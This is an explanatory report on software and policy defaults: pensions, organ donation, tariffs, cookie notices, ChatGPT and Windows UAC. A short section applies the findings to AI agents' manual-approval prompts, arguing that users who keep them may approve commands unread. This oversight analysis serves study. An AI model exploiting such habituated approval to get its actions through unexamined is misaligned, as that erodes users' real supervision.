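Replication Index also shows how *d* can mislead. The largest effect in the data, 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions. Everyone who finished the main course got the same score, which made the standard deviation very small and *d* very large. When the same researchers measured the calories in the whole meal, *d* was about 0.80. Percentage points are safer for a forecast because they don't depend on a standard deviation.

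Government trials are another check, because the agencies that run them keep records of the failures too. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) found that nudges in academic papers raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in trials by American government "nudge units". Data Colada calculates that dropping a single study of how shoppers choose bananas lowers the academic average to 6.4 points. According to Choi and colleagues, DellaVigna and Linos attribute 60–70% of the gap to publication bias. However, DellaVigna and Linos left out nudges that change a default, so their results don't justify scaling down a default effect by the same ratio.

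More recent pooled work also deals mainly with nudges as a whole. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was small and positive but indistinguishable from zero after correction, and no feature reliably identified where nudges work. Most of the 14 were of low or critically low quality. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about climate behaviour. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, not on whether they decide quickly or carefully.

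### Whether people had time to decide

White and colleagues disagree with that last point, at least for defaults. In their first experiment, they gave 122 online participants a ten-cent bonus and the chance to donate it to a children's cancer charity. Half would donate unless they clicked a smiley face, and the other half would donate only if they clicked it. In later experiments, the researchers limited how long people had to decide, sometimes to two seconds. Defaults had a clear effect on hurried decisions and little or no effect on slower ones, even when people didn't know their time was limited.

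Two earlier studies, on light bulbs and hotel amenities, had found that decision time made no difference. White and colleagues reply that nobody in those studies had to decide quickly enough. A bigger problem with applying their result is that they asked every participant to choose, whereas a user who never opens the settings menu has months to decide and never does. Their own list of past studies includes pension enrolment as a slow decision with a strong default effect. Their finding therefore applies best to a choice that appears on screen while someone is trying to do something else.

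The evidence on defaults and the evidence on other nudges give quite different answers:

| Source | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults only | *d* = 0.68, or 0.80 after filling gaps |
| Maier and colleagues | Structure nudges, including defaults | 0.58, falling to 0.12 or 0.23 |
| Maier and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43, falling to 0.04 |
| DellaVigna and Linos | Nudges other than defaults | 8.7 points in journals, 1.4 in government trials |
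| White and colleagues | Defaults on small donations | Clear when hurried, trivial or absent otherwise |

The first two rows matter most here. They justify starting a little below the published 27 points, perhaps at 25, and treating the low end of the range as a real possibility, but they don't justify starting at zero. Maier and colleagues found their strongest evidence for a zero average in finance, yet some of the largest default effects on record come from pension plans, in datasets that each cover thousands of employees.

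### Pension enrolment from 2001 onward

In an American 401(k) plan, employees put a percentage of their pay into a retirement account, and the employer often adds a matching amount. Traditionally, employees had to sign up. Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) compared employees whom a large company enrolled automatically with those hired under the old system. According to NBER, participation among employees with 3 to 15 months at the company rose from 37% to 86%. White and colleagues give 50% for the earlier hires, probably because those employees were counted later, when more of them had signed up. The default effect is therefore 49 or 36 percentage points, depending on which comparison figure is used.

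The 86% includes people who stayed in the plan but changed their contribution or their investments. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled had changed nothing. The two-thirds figure is the relevant one for forecasting how many users will leave every part of a preset configuration alone, though it was counted within only 15 months.

In later, longer studies at several other large employers, automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months but by only 31 to 34 points after three years. The gap narrowed largely because employees under opt-in gradually joined. At one company, about 55% of employees under opt-in had joined by their second month and 80% by their twentieth, while automatic enrolment brought in about 95% almost at once.

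Evidence from another employer shows that many of these latecomers had wanted to save from the start. The employer first required new employees to make an active choice about the plan, then switched to opt-in. Participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher under active choice, and the opt-in group took two and a half years to reach the same level. The opt-in default had delayed people who would have joined if asked. A default that goes against what most people want can therefore have a large effect in the first months and a much smaller one later. The effect is less likely to fade when most people like the default.

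The contribution rate is a more exact test than participation, because there are many rates to choose from. One company first enrolled people at 3% of pay and later at 6%, which was the lowest rate that earned the full employer match. After 15 to 24 months, employees had settled as follows:

| Contribution | Hired under a 3% default | Hired under a 6% default |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of pay | 28% | 4% |
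| 6% of pay | 24% | 49% |

The default effect was almost the same for both rates, at 24 percentage points for the 3% default and 25 for the 6% default. But only 28% of employees stayed at the 3% default, compared with 49% at the 6% default, because many more people would have chosen 6% anyway.

### How a gain of 2.6 points became 0.6

Choi and colleagues asked how much automatic enrolment and automatic escalation increase retirement saving in the long run. Under automatic escalation, an employee's contribution rises by 1% of pay each year, up to a limit, unless the employee stops it. They studied nine American firms that introduced one or both policies between 2005 and 2011. The policies applied only to new hires, so the researchers could compare 62,430 people who joined in the year after a change with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

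They rebuilt each employee's account month by month, using the same 5% annual return for everyone so that luck in the markets wouldn't affect the comparison:

*b*ₜ = 1.05^(1/12) × *b*ₜ₋₁ + *c*ₜ(1 + *m*ₜ*v*) / 12

Here *b* is the balance as a multiple of annual salary, *c* is the employee's contribution rate, *m* is the employer's match per dollar, and *v* is the share of the match that the employee keeps on leaving. They then subtracted typical withdrawals and calculated the constant contribution rate that would have left the same amount in the account.

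Earlier studies had mostly looked at the first year. Projecting the first year forward, and assuming that 85% of people accept each escalation, gives an average gain of 2.6% of pay across the nine firms. With everything included, the gain is 0.6%. For the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, NBER breaks the fall into steps:

| What the estimate takes into account | Gain, as % of pay |
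|---|---|
| First year only, projected forward | 2.2 |
| Actual contributions over five years | 1.8 |
| Employer money lost by leaving early | 1.5 |
| Savings withdrawn on leaving | 0.6 |

Choi and colleagues give four reasons for the shrinkage across all nine firms, and only two of them involve people overriding or catching up with a default. The first is that employees without automatic enrolment raised their contributions over time. This accounts for the fall from 2.2 to 1.8 in the table, a quarter of the total. The gap between employees with and without automatic enrolment closed at two of the four firms, but at another both groups raised their contributions in parallel for five years.

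The remaining firm had the highest default, at 5% of pay, but the smallest gain, because its employees already saved a lot. Automatic enrolment kept more of them in the plan, but average contributions were similar with and without it. Some people had apparently settled for the default when they would otherwise have saved more.

The second reason is that many people declined to escalate. In a larger set of 21 plans, acceptance averaged 43% on the first escalation date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Earlier work put acceptance at 85%, mostly because it counted who had opted out before the first increase was due. At the two firms that added escalation to an existing plan, using actual acceptance lowered the estimated gain by 0.9% of pay. That is about two-thirds of the total fall at those firms, before adjusting for differences between the groups.

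The acceptance figures are low partly because they include people who were already at or above the limit and had nothing to escalate. At one firm, only 17% of all employees escalated, but 43% of those below the limit did. But a few people would have raised their contribution by exactly one point on that date anyway. At the two escalation-only firms, 30% and 27% of employees escalated, compared with 3% and 2% of the earlier hires on an equivalent date. The default effects were therefore 27 and 25 percentage points, close to the pooled average for defaults.

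The other two reasons are specific to pensions. Many employees leave before they have earned the right to keep the employer's match, and people who leave cash out 42% of their balances on average. Neither has much to do with whether people keep a default. Together they account for three-quarters of the fall in the enrolment-only firms, so a forecaster who treated the drop from 2.2 to 0.6 as the rate at which people abandon defaults would greatly overestimate that rate.

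The contribution records show that employees were more active than the early studies suggested. At the firms with automatic enrolment alone, about half of the employees still there after five years had changed their contribution at least twice since their fourth month, and about a third had changed it at least three times.

### Evidence that defaults can hold better

Acceptance of escalation is higher at Vanguard, a large plan administrator, where it was 63%, 63% and 60% after one, two and three years. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their own study may have noticed the escalation dates more. Administrators also handle contribution changes differently. At Vanguard, someone who changes their contribution must also say whether they want to keep escalating, with their previous answer already selected. Two other administrators, Voya and Empower, stop escalation automatically when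 an employee changes the rate. How long a default lasts can therefore depend on what happens to it when someone changes a related setting.

Higher acceptance added only a little to saving. When Choi and colleagues raised acceptance to Vanguard's levels in their model, the gain from escalation alone rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of pay, and the gain from introducing both policies together rose from 0.8% to 1.1%. They consider even these figures optimistic, because most people who accepted an escalation would have raised their contribution at a similar rate without it. They also caution that their sample is small, and the result for escalation alone rests on two firms.

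Britain's stable opt-out rates are further evidence that defaults can hold, though the employer's contribution was rising there too.

### Turning the evidence into a starting number

A forecast of retention needs two quantities, the share of passive users (*p*) and the share of everyone else who would choose the default option anyway (*q*):

retention = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*

Based on the evidence on defaults, 25% is a reasonable starting estimate for *p*, with 5% and 60% as plausible low and high values. This evidence can't be used to estimate *q*, which depends on whether users like the particular setting.

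| Passive users | If 20% of the others choose it | If 50% do | If 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 53% | 81% |
| 25% | 40% | 63% | 85% |
| 60% | 68% | 80% | 92% |

Retention of about 80% appears in both the top and bottom rows. Someone who starts from Madrian and Shea's 86% in effect assumes favourable values for both quantities. That figure also comes from pension enrolment, a decision that people find hard and that most were glad to have made for them. It is better to start from the whole range and move within it only for a specific reason.

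The forecast also needs to specify a date, because *p* falls as people get round to choosing. In the pension studies, *p* was at least 50% after six months and about a third after three years. People can easily forget a contribution rate for years, but they see some software settings every day, so a starting value of *p* taken from a one-off choice could go out of date much sooner for them.

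## Checking whether a kept setting changes what happens

A retention forecast estimates how many people will keep a default, but developers and governments set defaults to change some other outcome. Almost everyone keeps the default for organ donation, yet the number of donors barely changed when countries switched it.

### The study that made organ donation famous

An opt-out law presumes that adults agree to donate their organs after death unless they have objected. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. One group imagined moving to a state where residents were not donors unless they chose to be, and a second imagined moving to one where residents were donors unless they objected. Both groups could change their status with one click. A third group had to choose without a default.

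Under opt-in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% under opt-out and 79% when people had to choose. The difference between opt-in and opt-out, 40 percentage points, is the default effect. About 42 of every 100 people would be donors under either default, 18 would be donors under neither, and 40 were passive, meaning they would keep whichever default they were given. The 79% figure suggests that around 37 of those 40 would have said yes if asked. Each group had only about 54 people, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that an opt-out default matches what most people want.

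Johnson and Goldstein then compared 11 European countries. In the four opt-in countries, between 4% (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) of the population had registered as donors. In the seven opt-out countries, between 86% (Sweden) and 99.98% (Austria) had not objected. The Dutch had reached only 28% even after a mailing of more than 12 million letters to a country of 15.8 million people.

Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, criticises well-known writers for presenting these figures as the share of people willing to donate. Austria's 99.98% includes everyone who never registered an objection, even those who had never thought about it. The low figures for opt-in countries understate willingness to donate. According to Schulze Spuentrup (2023), 56% of Europeans were willing to donate in 2006, while 12% held a donor card.

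Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised the number of deceased donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of 16%. They used data from 1991 to 2001 and allowed for differences in religion, education and transplant services. Average consent on paper differed much more, at 98% in opt-out countries and 15% in opt-in countries.

### What later comparisons found

*Comparison of organ donation and transplantation rates between opt-out and opt-in systems* (Arshad, Anderson and Sharif, 2019) compared 35 wealthy countries using 2016 figures. The 17 opt-out countries had 20.3 deceased donors per million people and the 18 opt-in countries had 15.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. Opt-out countries also had far fewer living donors, at 4.8 per million against 15.7. Total transplant rates were almost the same, at 63.6 and 61.7 per million.

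This is weaker evidence against an effect than it may appear. The gap of 4.9 donors per million is larger than the one Johnson and Goldstein estimated, and a real effect of that size could fail a significance test with only 35 very different countries. But the gap might equally come from better hospitals or more fatal strokes, because comparing countries at one moment can't separate the effect of the default from that of their other differences.

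Following the same country before and after a change of law avoids much of this problem. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, looked for countries that had switched from opt-in to opt-out by the end of 2019. Of 39 opt-out countries, only Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales had enough usable data. Many of the others had switched before reliable records began, and some had presumed consent in practice before it became law.

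Donation was already rising in these countries, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted that rise as an effect of the new law. Dallacker and colleagues therefore estimated the trend and the effect of the switch together. The odds that a person became a donor rose by 2.7% a year regardless of the law. The switch itself was associated with a 1.7% decrease in those odds, with a 95% interval from a 6.6% decrease to a 3.5% increase. They also checked whether donations grew faster after the switch, in case the law needed time to work, and found no sign that they did.

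The interval excludes the 16% increase in the 2003 study, but it may be too narrow because the model doesn't allow for unexplained shocks that affect a whole country in one year. Five countries also can't represent every health system. *Crowding out effects of opt out defaults*, which covers countries that switched between 2000 and 2023, found a rise in deceased donors that was also not statistically significant.

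### The record in Britain and the Netherlands

Wales introduced its opt-out law in December 2015 and England followed in May 2020, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt out legislation reports*. Scotland and Northern Ireland have since done the same. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) counted 28.6 million people registered as donors across the United Kingdom (42% of the population) and 2.8 million who had opted out (4.2%). UK consent is now about 96% if everyone who has not opted out is counted as consenting, as in the 2003 chart, but more than half the population has recorded no decision.

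Families have become less willing to agree over the same period. *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales* (2024) compared consent rates, meaning the share of families approached who supported donation, in the spring quarters of 2019 and 2023:

| | April–June 2019 | April–June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| England | 68.3% (opt-in) | 63.2% (opt-out) |
| Scotland | 63.0% (opt-in) | 60.5% (opt-out) |
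| Wales | 63.6% (opt-out) | 56.3% (opt-out) |

Consent also fell in Wales, where the law didn't change between the two dates, so the new laws in England and Scotland can't fully explain the drop. The pandemic began just before England's law changed, which makes that law's effect especially hard to isolate. Wales is also small, so a single quarter there involves few families. Still, the table shows that an opt-out law doesn't guarantee a high rate of consent.

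Consent across the United Kingdom has kept falling, from 69% in 2020/21 to 57% in 2025/26 (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2026). The number of deceased donors stayed fairly level, going from 1,397 in 2021/22 to 1,429 in 2025/26, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026). Within that total, donors after brain death fell from 785 to 636, while donors whose hearts had stopped rose from 612 to 793. *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2025) shows that the total for England alone was also fairly level, with 1,207 donors in 2021/22 and 1,189 in 2024/25. Both sets of donor figures begin after England's law changed, so they can't measure its effect, but neither shows much growth as people got used to it.

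The Netherlands also moved to opt-out, after its parliament passed the bill by the smallest possible majority in 2018. Dallacker and colleagues left it out, along with England, because the change was too recent to show a trend. *Changing to an Opt Out System for Organ Donation* (Jansen, Williment and colleagues, 2022) explains that the Dutch system requires people to register, while the English one leaves it voluntary. The Dutch case may eventually help show whether pressing people to record a decision works better than relying on their silence.

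### Why the effect fades

A registered or presumed yes is only an early step towards a transplant. Hospital staff must recognise that a dying patient could donate, carry out the necessary tests and refer the patient to specialist nurses. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual PDA report* found that the testing rate for brain death in Britain fell from 82% to 72% over five years. Changing the law doesn't make hospitals carry out those tests. Spain now has the world's highest donation rate, but its rate didn't rise for ten years after it adopted an opt-out law in 1979. Dallacker and colleagues cite work that attributes the eventual rise to changes such as education programmes and a national network of transplant coordinators.

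The hospital then asks the family. British law presumes consent, but donation goes ahead only with the family's support. In 2025/26, families refused in 602 (55%) of the 1,092 cases of presumed consent. When families knew that their relative had made a clear decision to donate, almost 90% supported it, although 167 families overruled such a decision. In 2024/25, according to Kidney Care UK's *Public urged to talk about organ donation*, families refused in 520 cases of presumed consent and overruled 173 stated decisions.

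People who register probably tend to have relatives who favour donation anyway, which would explain part of the gap between 45% and 90%. But a family also learns very little from silence. Dallacker and colleagues describe experiments in which people saw a presumed wish to donate as weaker and more ambiguous than a stated one. A daughter who knows that her father registered can carry out his decision, but if he only failed to object, she has to guess what he wanted, and the legal presumption that he consented may not persuade her.

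Families can also agree to donation under opt-in when the person never registered, so the default changes less than it seems to. If hospitals respect the wishes of both the dead person and the family, the default decides the outcome only when neither has expressed a preference. Dallacker and colleagues report an earlier analysis of such cases, which estimated that switching to opt-out would by itself increase organ recovery by 0% to 5%.

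An opt-out law might also discourage people from recording a decision. First-time registrations in Britain fell by 27% between 2019/20 and 2024/25, from 1 million to 727,000. NHS Blood and Transplant suggests that the law may have caused apathy, but it also blames the end of partnerships with doctors' surgeries and the pharmacy chain Boots, which used to sign people up. If the law did contribute, it left some people without a recorded decision, which families usually honour, and with only presumed consent, which families often overrule.

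### What defenders of opt-out reply

Some researchers still think that opt-out laws increase donation. In *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (2004), Johnson and Goldstein again found significantly more donations in opt-out countries after statistical adjustment. In a 2019 review, *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum also lean towards thinking that presumed consent helps, but they call it one factor among many and stress investment in hospitals. An expert report described in NHS Blood and Transplant's *International experts advise on action to support more families to say yes* says Britain's new laws have had positive effects, including showing that the government supports donation.

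Dallacker and colleagues object that the earlier before-and-after studies in that 2019 review didn't control for existing trends. That is a serious weakness when donation was already rising, and a good reason to trust their own result more, even though it covers only five countries. Their result doesn't rule out a modest effect in places that also train staff and prepare families. But even the larger estimates are small compared with a difference of more than 80 percentage points in registered consent.

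### A tariff that changed behaviour among people who merely stayed

Organ donation is an extreme case because the person who kept the default is dead by the time it applies, and someone else has to act. An electricity trial in Sacramento, California, shows what can happen when people live with a default they kept.

In *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020) studied households that the local utility had randomly assigned to different offers for the summers of 2012 and 2013. One new tariff charged 75 cents per kilowatt-hour between 4 and 7 p.m. on twelve "event days" each summer, and slightly less than usual at other times. The other charged 27 cents during those hours on every working day. Some households had to opt in to a new tariff, while others went onto it automatically and could opt out.

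| | Event-day tariff | Every-working-day tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the tariff under opt-in | 20.1% | 19.3% |
| Share on the tariff under opt-out | 96.0% | 97.9% |
| Passive users (the difference) | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| Cut in event-day use by households that opted in | 0.658 kWh per hour | 0.480 kWh per hour |
| Cut in event-day use by passive households | 0.242 kWh per hour | 0.051 kWh per hour |

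About three-quarters of households were passive, more than the 60% used as the high value in the starting estimate. Little money was involved, since more than nine in ten households would have seen their monthly bill change by less than $10 if they changed nothing else. Working out which tariff was better also took effort, and customers generally trusted the utility. A forecaster should therefore allow for more than 60% passive users when a setting has low stakes and its options are hard to compare.

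By the end of the second summer, 18.9% and 89.4% of the remaining households were on the event-day tariff, a gap of 70.5 points. The gap stayed stable partly because the rules barred households in the opt-in group from joining after the first June, so they couldn't catch up gradually the way employees did in the pension studies.

The trial's more unusual result concerns what the passive households did next. Nobody can say which individual households in the opt-out group were passive, but random assignment makes it possible to calculate their average response. On event days, the opt-out offer reduced use by 0.305 kWh per hour for each household that received it, and the opt-in offer by 0.129. The difference must come from the passive households, if those who would have opted in respond equally under both offers. Dividing by their share gives:

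(0.305 − 0.129) / 0.759 ≈ 0.23 kWh per hour

Fowlie and colleagues' fuller calculation gives 0.242 for passive households, a cut of about 10%. Households that chose the tariff cut their use by about 26%. Each passive household therefore cut its use by a little over a third as much, but there were nearly four times as many of them, so they produced more than half of the total reduction under the opt-out offer. That offer saved over twice as much electricity as the opt-in offer.

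Slightly more households stayed on the other tariff, but on the same hot afternoons its passive households reduced their use by only about 2%, roughly a tenth of the reduction among willing households. The 2% estimate is only marginally significant. The volunteers may also have been unusually keen, because the utility had told this tariff's opt-in group that their start might be delayed. Still, the two tariffs had very different effects on passive households despite almost the same retention.

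Customers on the event-day tariff got at least a day's warning, and the utility offered households on both tariffs a display showing the current price. Some could also have reprogrammed a thermostat once and saved electricity without thinking about it again. Passive households on the event-day tariff cut their use more in the second summer than in the first, while willing households cut theirs less. Households whose bills had jumped by more than 20% in the first year made particularly large further cuts in the second, possibly because the higher bill caught their attention.

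### Forecasting oversight separately from retention

Manual approval provides human oversight only if someone reads the requests, so that is the outcome to check, as electricity savings are for an energy setting. Assuming that everyone who keeps manual approval is supervising the AI repeats the mistake of assuming that 99.98% of Austrians are willing organ donors because they haven't opted out.

The electricity calculation suggests how to forecast the two separately. With *a* and *p* again standing for the users who want manual approval and the passive users, let *e*ₐ and *e*ₚ be the shares of risky requests that each group examines properly. If every user receives the same number of risky requests and manual approval is the default, then

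share still in manual approval = *a* + *p*

share of all risky requests that a person examines = *a* × *e*ₐ + *p* × *e*ₚ

In the earlier hypothetical company, 15% of users wanted manual approval (*a*) and 40% kept it passively (*p*), so 55% kept it in total. Suppose that those who wanted it examine 60% of risky requests and passive users examine 10%. A person would then examine 9% + 4% = 13% of all risky requests, even though more than half of users kept the setting. If passive users examined 40% instead, the total would be 25%, with the same share of users keeping the setting.

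Approval rates can't supply *e*ₐ and *e*ₚ, so a developer has to observe how people treat requests that they ought to refuse.

In the electricity trial, many weak responses added up to more than a few strong ones, but that may not justify defaulting everyone into manual approval. A household that ignored its new tariff left the grid no worse off than before. A user who approves commands without reading them may be less safe than she would be under automatic review, where a model would at least have checked each one. She also gets little correction. A household with expensive habits gets a large electricity bill, but a user who approves a hundred harmless commands unread sees nothing go wrong.

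## Telling silent settings from settings that interrupt

Software defaults are generally either silent or interrupting. A silent setting places no noticeable burden on its user from day to day, much like a pension rate or an electricity tariff, which people can keep for years without doing anything. An interrupting setting makes the user stop and respond whenever it applies. Manual approval is interrupting because the user has to answer a prompt every time the agent tries to run a command.

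Under the switching rule, silent settings should last longer for two reasons. Changing one brings almost no daily benefit, so people stay with it even when switching takes little effort. Nothing draws attention to the setting either, which is how some of the paid search users forgot they were still on Bing. The burden of keeping an interrupting setting grows with use, and every interruption reminds the user that the setting exists.

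### Consent boxes and advertising

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked 277 members of an online panel for permission to contact them about further health surveys. Each person saw one tick-box, with one of two wordings, either empty or already ticked. These shares agreed to further contact:

| Wording of the box | Box empty | Box already ticked |
|---|---|---|
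| "Notify me about more health surveys" | 48.2% | 73.8% |
| "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys" | 96.3% | 69.2% |

The 48-percentage-point gap between the two empty boxes combines the effects of the default and the wording. With the wording held constant, the default effect is 26 points for the first box and 27 for the second, almost exactly the pooled average for defaults. A second experiment with 235 people used yes and no buttons and found default effects of 29 and 33 points. Time spent online and education did not clearly change the default effect in either experiment.

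A later preregistered replication, *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023), casts some doubt on this. According to FORRT's *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, it found an effect of wording but none of the default. Participants were reading a scenario for a study, so they may have paid more attention to the question than someone hurrying through a sign-up form. If so, the result fits the idea that silent defaults work mainly on people who aren't paying attention to them. The result could also mean that the original effect was smaller than it appeared.

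Online advertising shows what happens when a setting goes years without interrupting users. In 2010, the American advertising industry started AdChoices, which lets people opt out of ads based on their browsing. A small icon on the ads leads to the opt-out website. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, examined transactions on an ad exchange and found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions came from users who had opted out, although people express strong privacy concerns in surveys. An impression is one ad shown once, so this figure isn't the share of users who opted out. It also doesn't show how many people would have accepted tracking if it had been off by default.

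The AdChoices icon also shows that a setting can be visible and still be silent, because readers can see it but don't have to click it to keep reading. Similarly, chatbot users can keep chatting without touching the switch that lets the company train on their conversations, so few people will probably change it.

### A silent setting inside an interruption

Cookie notices combine both kinds of setting. The notice interrupts the visitor, but the initial state of its boxes is a silent default that stays in place unless she changes it.

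*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) tested different notices on a German-language shopping site, with 82,890 visitors across three experiments. In one experiment, some visitors saw empty boxes and others saw the same boxes already ticked. About 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% of visitors when they were empty.

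Many visitors never answered the notice at all. Utz and colleagues also compared the visitors who accepted or declined every category with 3 million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies such notices to other websites:

| | Accepted all, boxes empty | Accepted all, boxes ticked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping site | 0.2% | 83.6% | 83 points |
| Cookiebot's customers | 5.6% | 98.8% | 93 points |

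These differences are larger than any default effect on pensions or tariffs, but they are a poor starting estimate for an autonomy setting. They leave out everyone who ignored the notice or made a mixed choice. Cookiebot's customers also chose whether to pre-tick the boxes, so the two groups of websites may differ in other ways.

A small survey helps explain why the boxes mattered so much. Of 61 people who had clicked the notice, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them, 13 said it was out of habit, and 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy. Most of them were getting rid of the notice, and they submitted the boxes as they were already set. Still, a firm preference can outlast the inconvenience of several extra clicks, which is what it took for 16% of those in the table who saw ticked boxes on the shopping site to decline everything.

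Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested how the buttons on these notices affect consent. They recruited 40 people in the United States, mostly students, and gave them a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to their ordinary browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though people could still refuse on a later page. In 93% of cases, participants never went past the first page. The four who always accepted said they were apathetic about privacy and "just did it to make the window go away".

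Some of the pop-ups blocked the page until the person answered, while others appeared in a banner along the edge. People ignored the banners almost four times as often, but among those who answered, the consent rate was the same for both designs.

An agent's approval prompt works much like a blocking pop-up. It stops the work until the user answers, and one of the answers lets the work continue. A user who wants the prompt gone therefore has a reason to press "yes" that is unrelated to the command. She can clear the prompt without opening the settings menu.

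Like the banks that sold overdraft cover, many website owners have arranged consent choices in their own favour. Nouwens and colleagues scanned 680 popular British websites in 2019 and found that 56% ticked optional boxes in advance, which European data protection law forbids, and half had no "reject all" button. Only 12% met three basic legal conditions.

### When ChatGPT began choosing the model

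Most ChatGPT users, for example, left the choice of model alone. Before August 2025, users had to switch by hand between models that answered quickly and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5, launched that month, was designed to choose the approach automatically (9to5Mac, 2025).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then published figures that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. The share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan, and from 7% to 24% on the paid Plus plan. Willison commented that the figures showed how few people had used the old menu to upgrade.

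That is probably right, though the figures measure daily use, not how many people ever used the menu. A Plus subscriber who chose a reasoning model once a week would be counted on only one day in seven. Altman also gave the figures within days of the launch, when curiosity about the new model was high and the rollout had only just begun. The automatic switcher had not worked for much of the first day. Even so, the share of Plus subscribers using reasoning more than tripled, which is hard to explain if most of the others had looked at the old menu and decided against using reasoning.

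The new default didn't suit everyone. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reports that on 13 August 2025 OpenAI gave users a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" and brought back more of the older models for Plus subscribers. Altman said most users would want Auto, and promised to make GPT-5's personality warmer. It is easy to overlook how much reasoning went into an answer, but a chatbot's tone is noticeable in every reply, so one change of default can be silent in one respect and hard to ignore in another.

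### The Windows prompt that most people kept

The evidence so far favours the division, but users left the best-documented interrupting setting in consumer software on much more than its reputation suggests. That setting is User Account Control, which Microsoft introduced in Windows Vista. Whenever a program tried to make a system-level change, such as installing software, the screen dimmed and the user had to approve or refuse. The editor of *Maximum PC* magazine wrote in 2008 that the feature was so annoying that most users turned it off almost at once.

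In Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008), an employee replied with data from 9 million sessions. User Account Control was on in 88% of consumer sessions in the last three months of 2007, up from 84% earlier. The employee openly admired the feature, and the data count sessions rather than people, but the figures are inconsistent with large numbers of users turning it off in the first few minutes.

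The prompts were rarer than the complaints suggest. Fathi, the vice president responsible for the core of Windows, reported in *User Account Control* that people saw at least one prompt in 50% of sessions in Vista's first months and 33% later. The share fell partly because software makers rewrote their programs to no longer need permission. The number of different programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149. Fathi also admitted that the off switch was hard to find. The rule can therefore explain why people left the prompts on, since putting up with them took little effort and turning them off took a fair amount.

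But people who kept the setting didn't necessarily use it as intended. Users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in Vista and 91% after its first major update. Fathi worried that they were responding out of habit. Psychologists call this habituation, the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. These approval rates alone aren't enough to establish habituation, and neither is Anthropic's 97%.

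Fathi's other evidence suggests that many users had failed to understand Vista's prompts, which is a different problem from having stopped reading them. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific reasons why a prompt had appeared. When Microsoft tested redesigned prompts, 83% could. Some of that improvement might wear off with repetition, because people in a usability test are seeing a new design for the first time, but the gap is large enough to suggest that better wording can partly fix the problem.

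Microsoft then weakened the default. Vista had let people choose only between prompts for every system change and no prompts. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, Windows 7 had four levels, and the new default no longer prompted people when they changed Windows' own settings, though it still did when another program tried to make a change.

DeVaan's *Update on UAC* describes the test behind this choice. Microsoft gave two groups of ordinary users an early version of Windows 7, one with the old level of prompting and one with the new. People found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which lasted until they turned the computer off or for one day, whichever was shorter. Users saw more than two prompts in about 15% of sessions at the old level and 4% at the new one. Malware infections didn't differ meaningfully between the groups, but DeVaan doesn't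 give the groups' sizes, and infections may have been too rare to reveal a difference. Computerworld reported that Microsoft later claimed Windows 7 would show 29% fewer of these prompts.

A company can weaken an interrupting default even when few users change it themselves. Most Vista users kept the prompts, but they complained so much that Microsoft reduced them for everyone. A forecast based only on whether users change their settings would have missed this.

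Counts of disabled prompts can also mislead because malware, not just users, can turn the prompts off. Computerworld's *Users turning off UAC put their PCs at risk, says Microsoft* reported that on one day, User Account Control was off on nearly 23% of the PCs that Microsoft had found to be infected with certain dangerous malware. That figure covers only infected PCs, and some of their owners may never have touched the setting.

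### What drivers leave switched on

Cars allow a comparison between features in the same vehicle. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation supported by American car insurers, has checked which safety features were on when owners brought their cars in for service. It looked at systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car.

In IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017), only 51% of 983 vehicles had their lane system on. These systems warn a driver who drifts out of the lane or steer the car back. Other crash-avoidance features were on in at least 90% of the vehicles that had them. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, repeated the exercise with 2,384 vehicles:

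| Feature | On in 2016 | On in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lane warning or prevention | 51% | 87% |
| Front crash warning or automatic braking | 93% | 96% |
| Visual speed warning | Not studied | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | Not studied | 14% |

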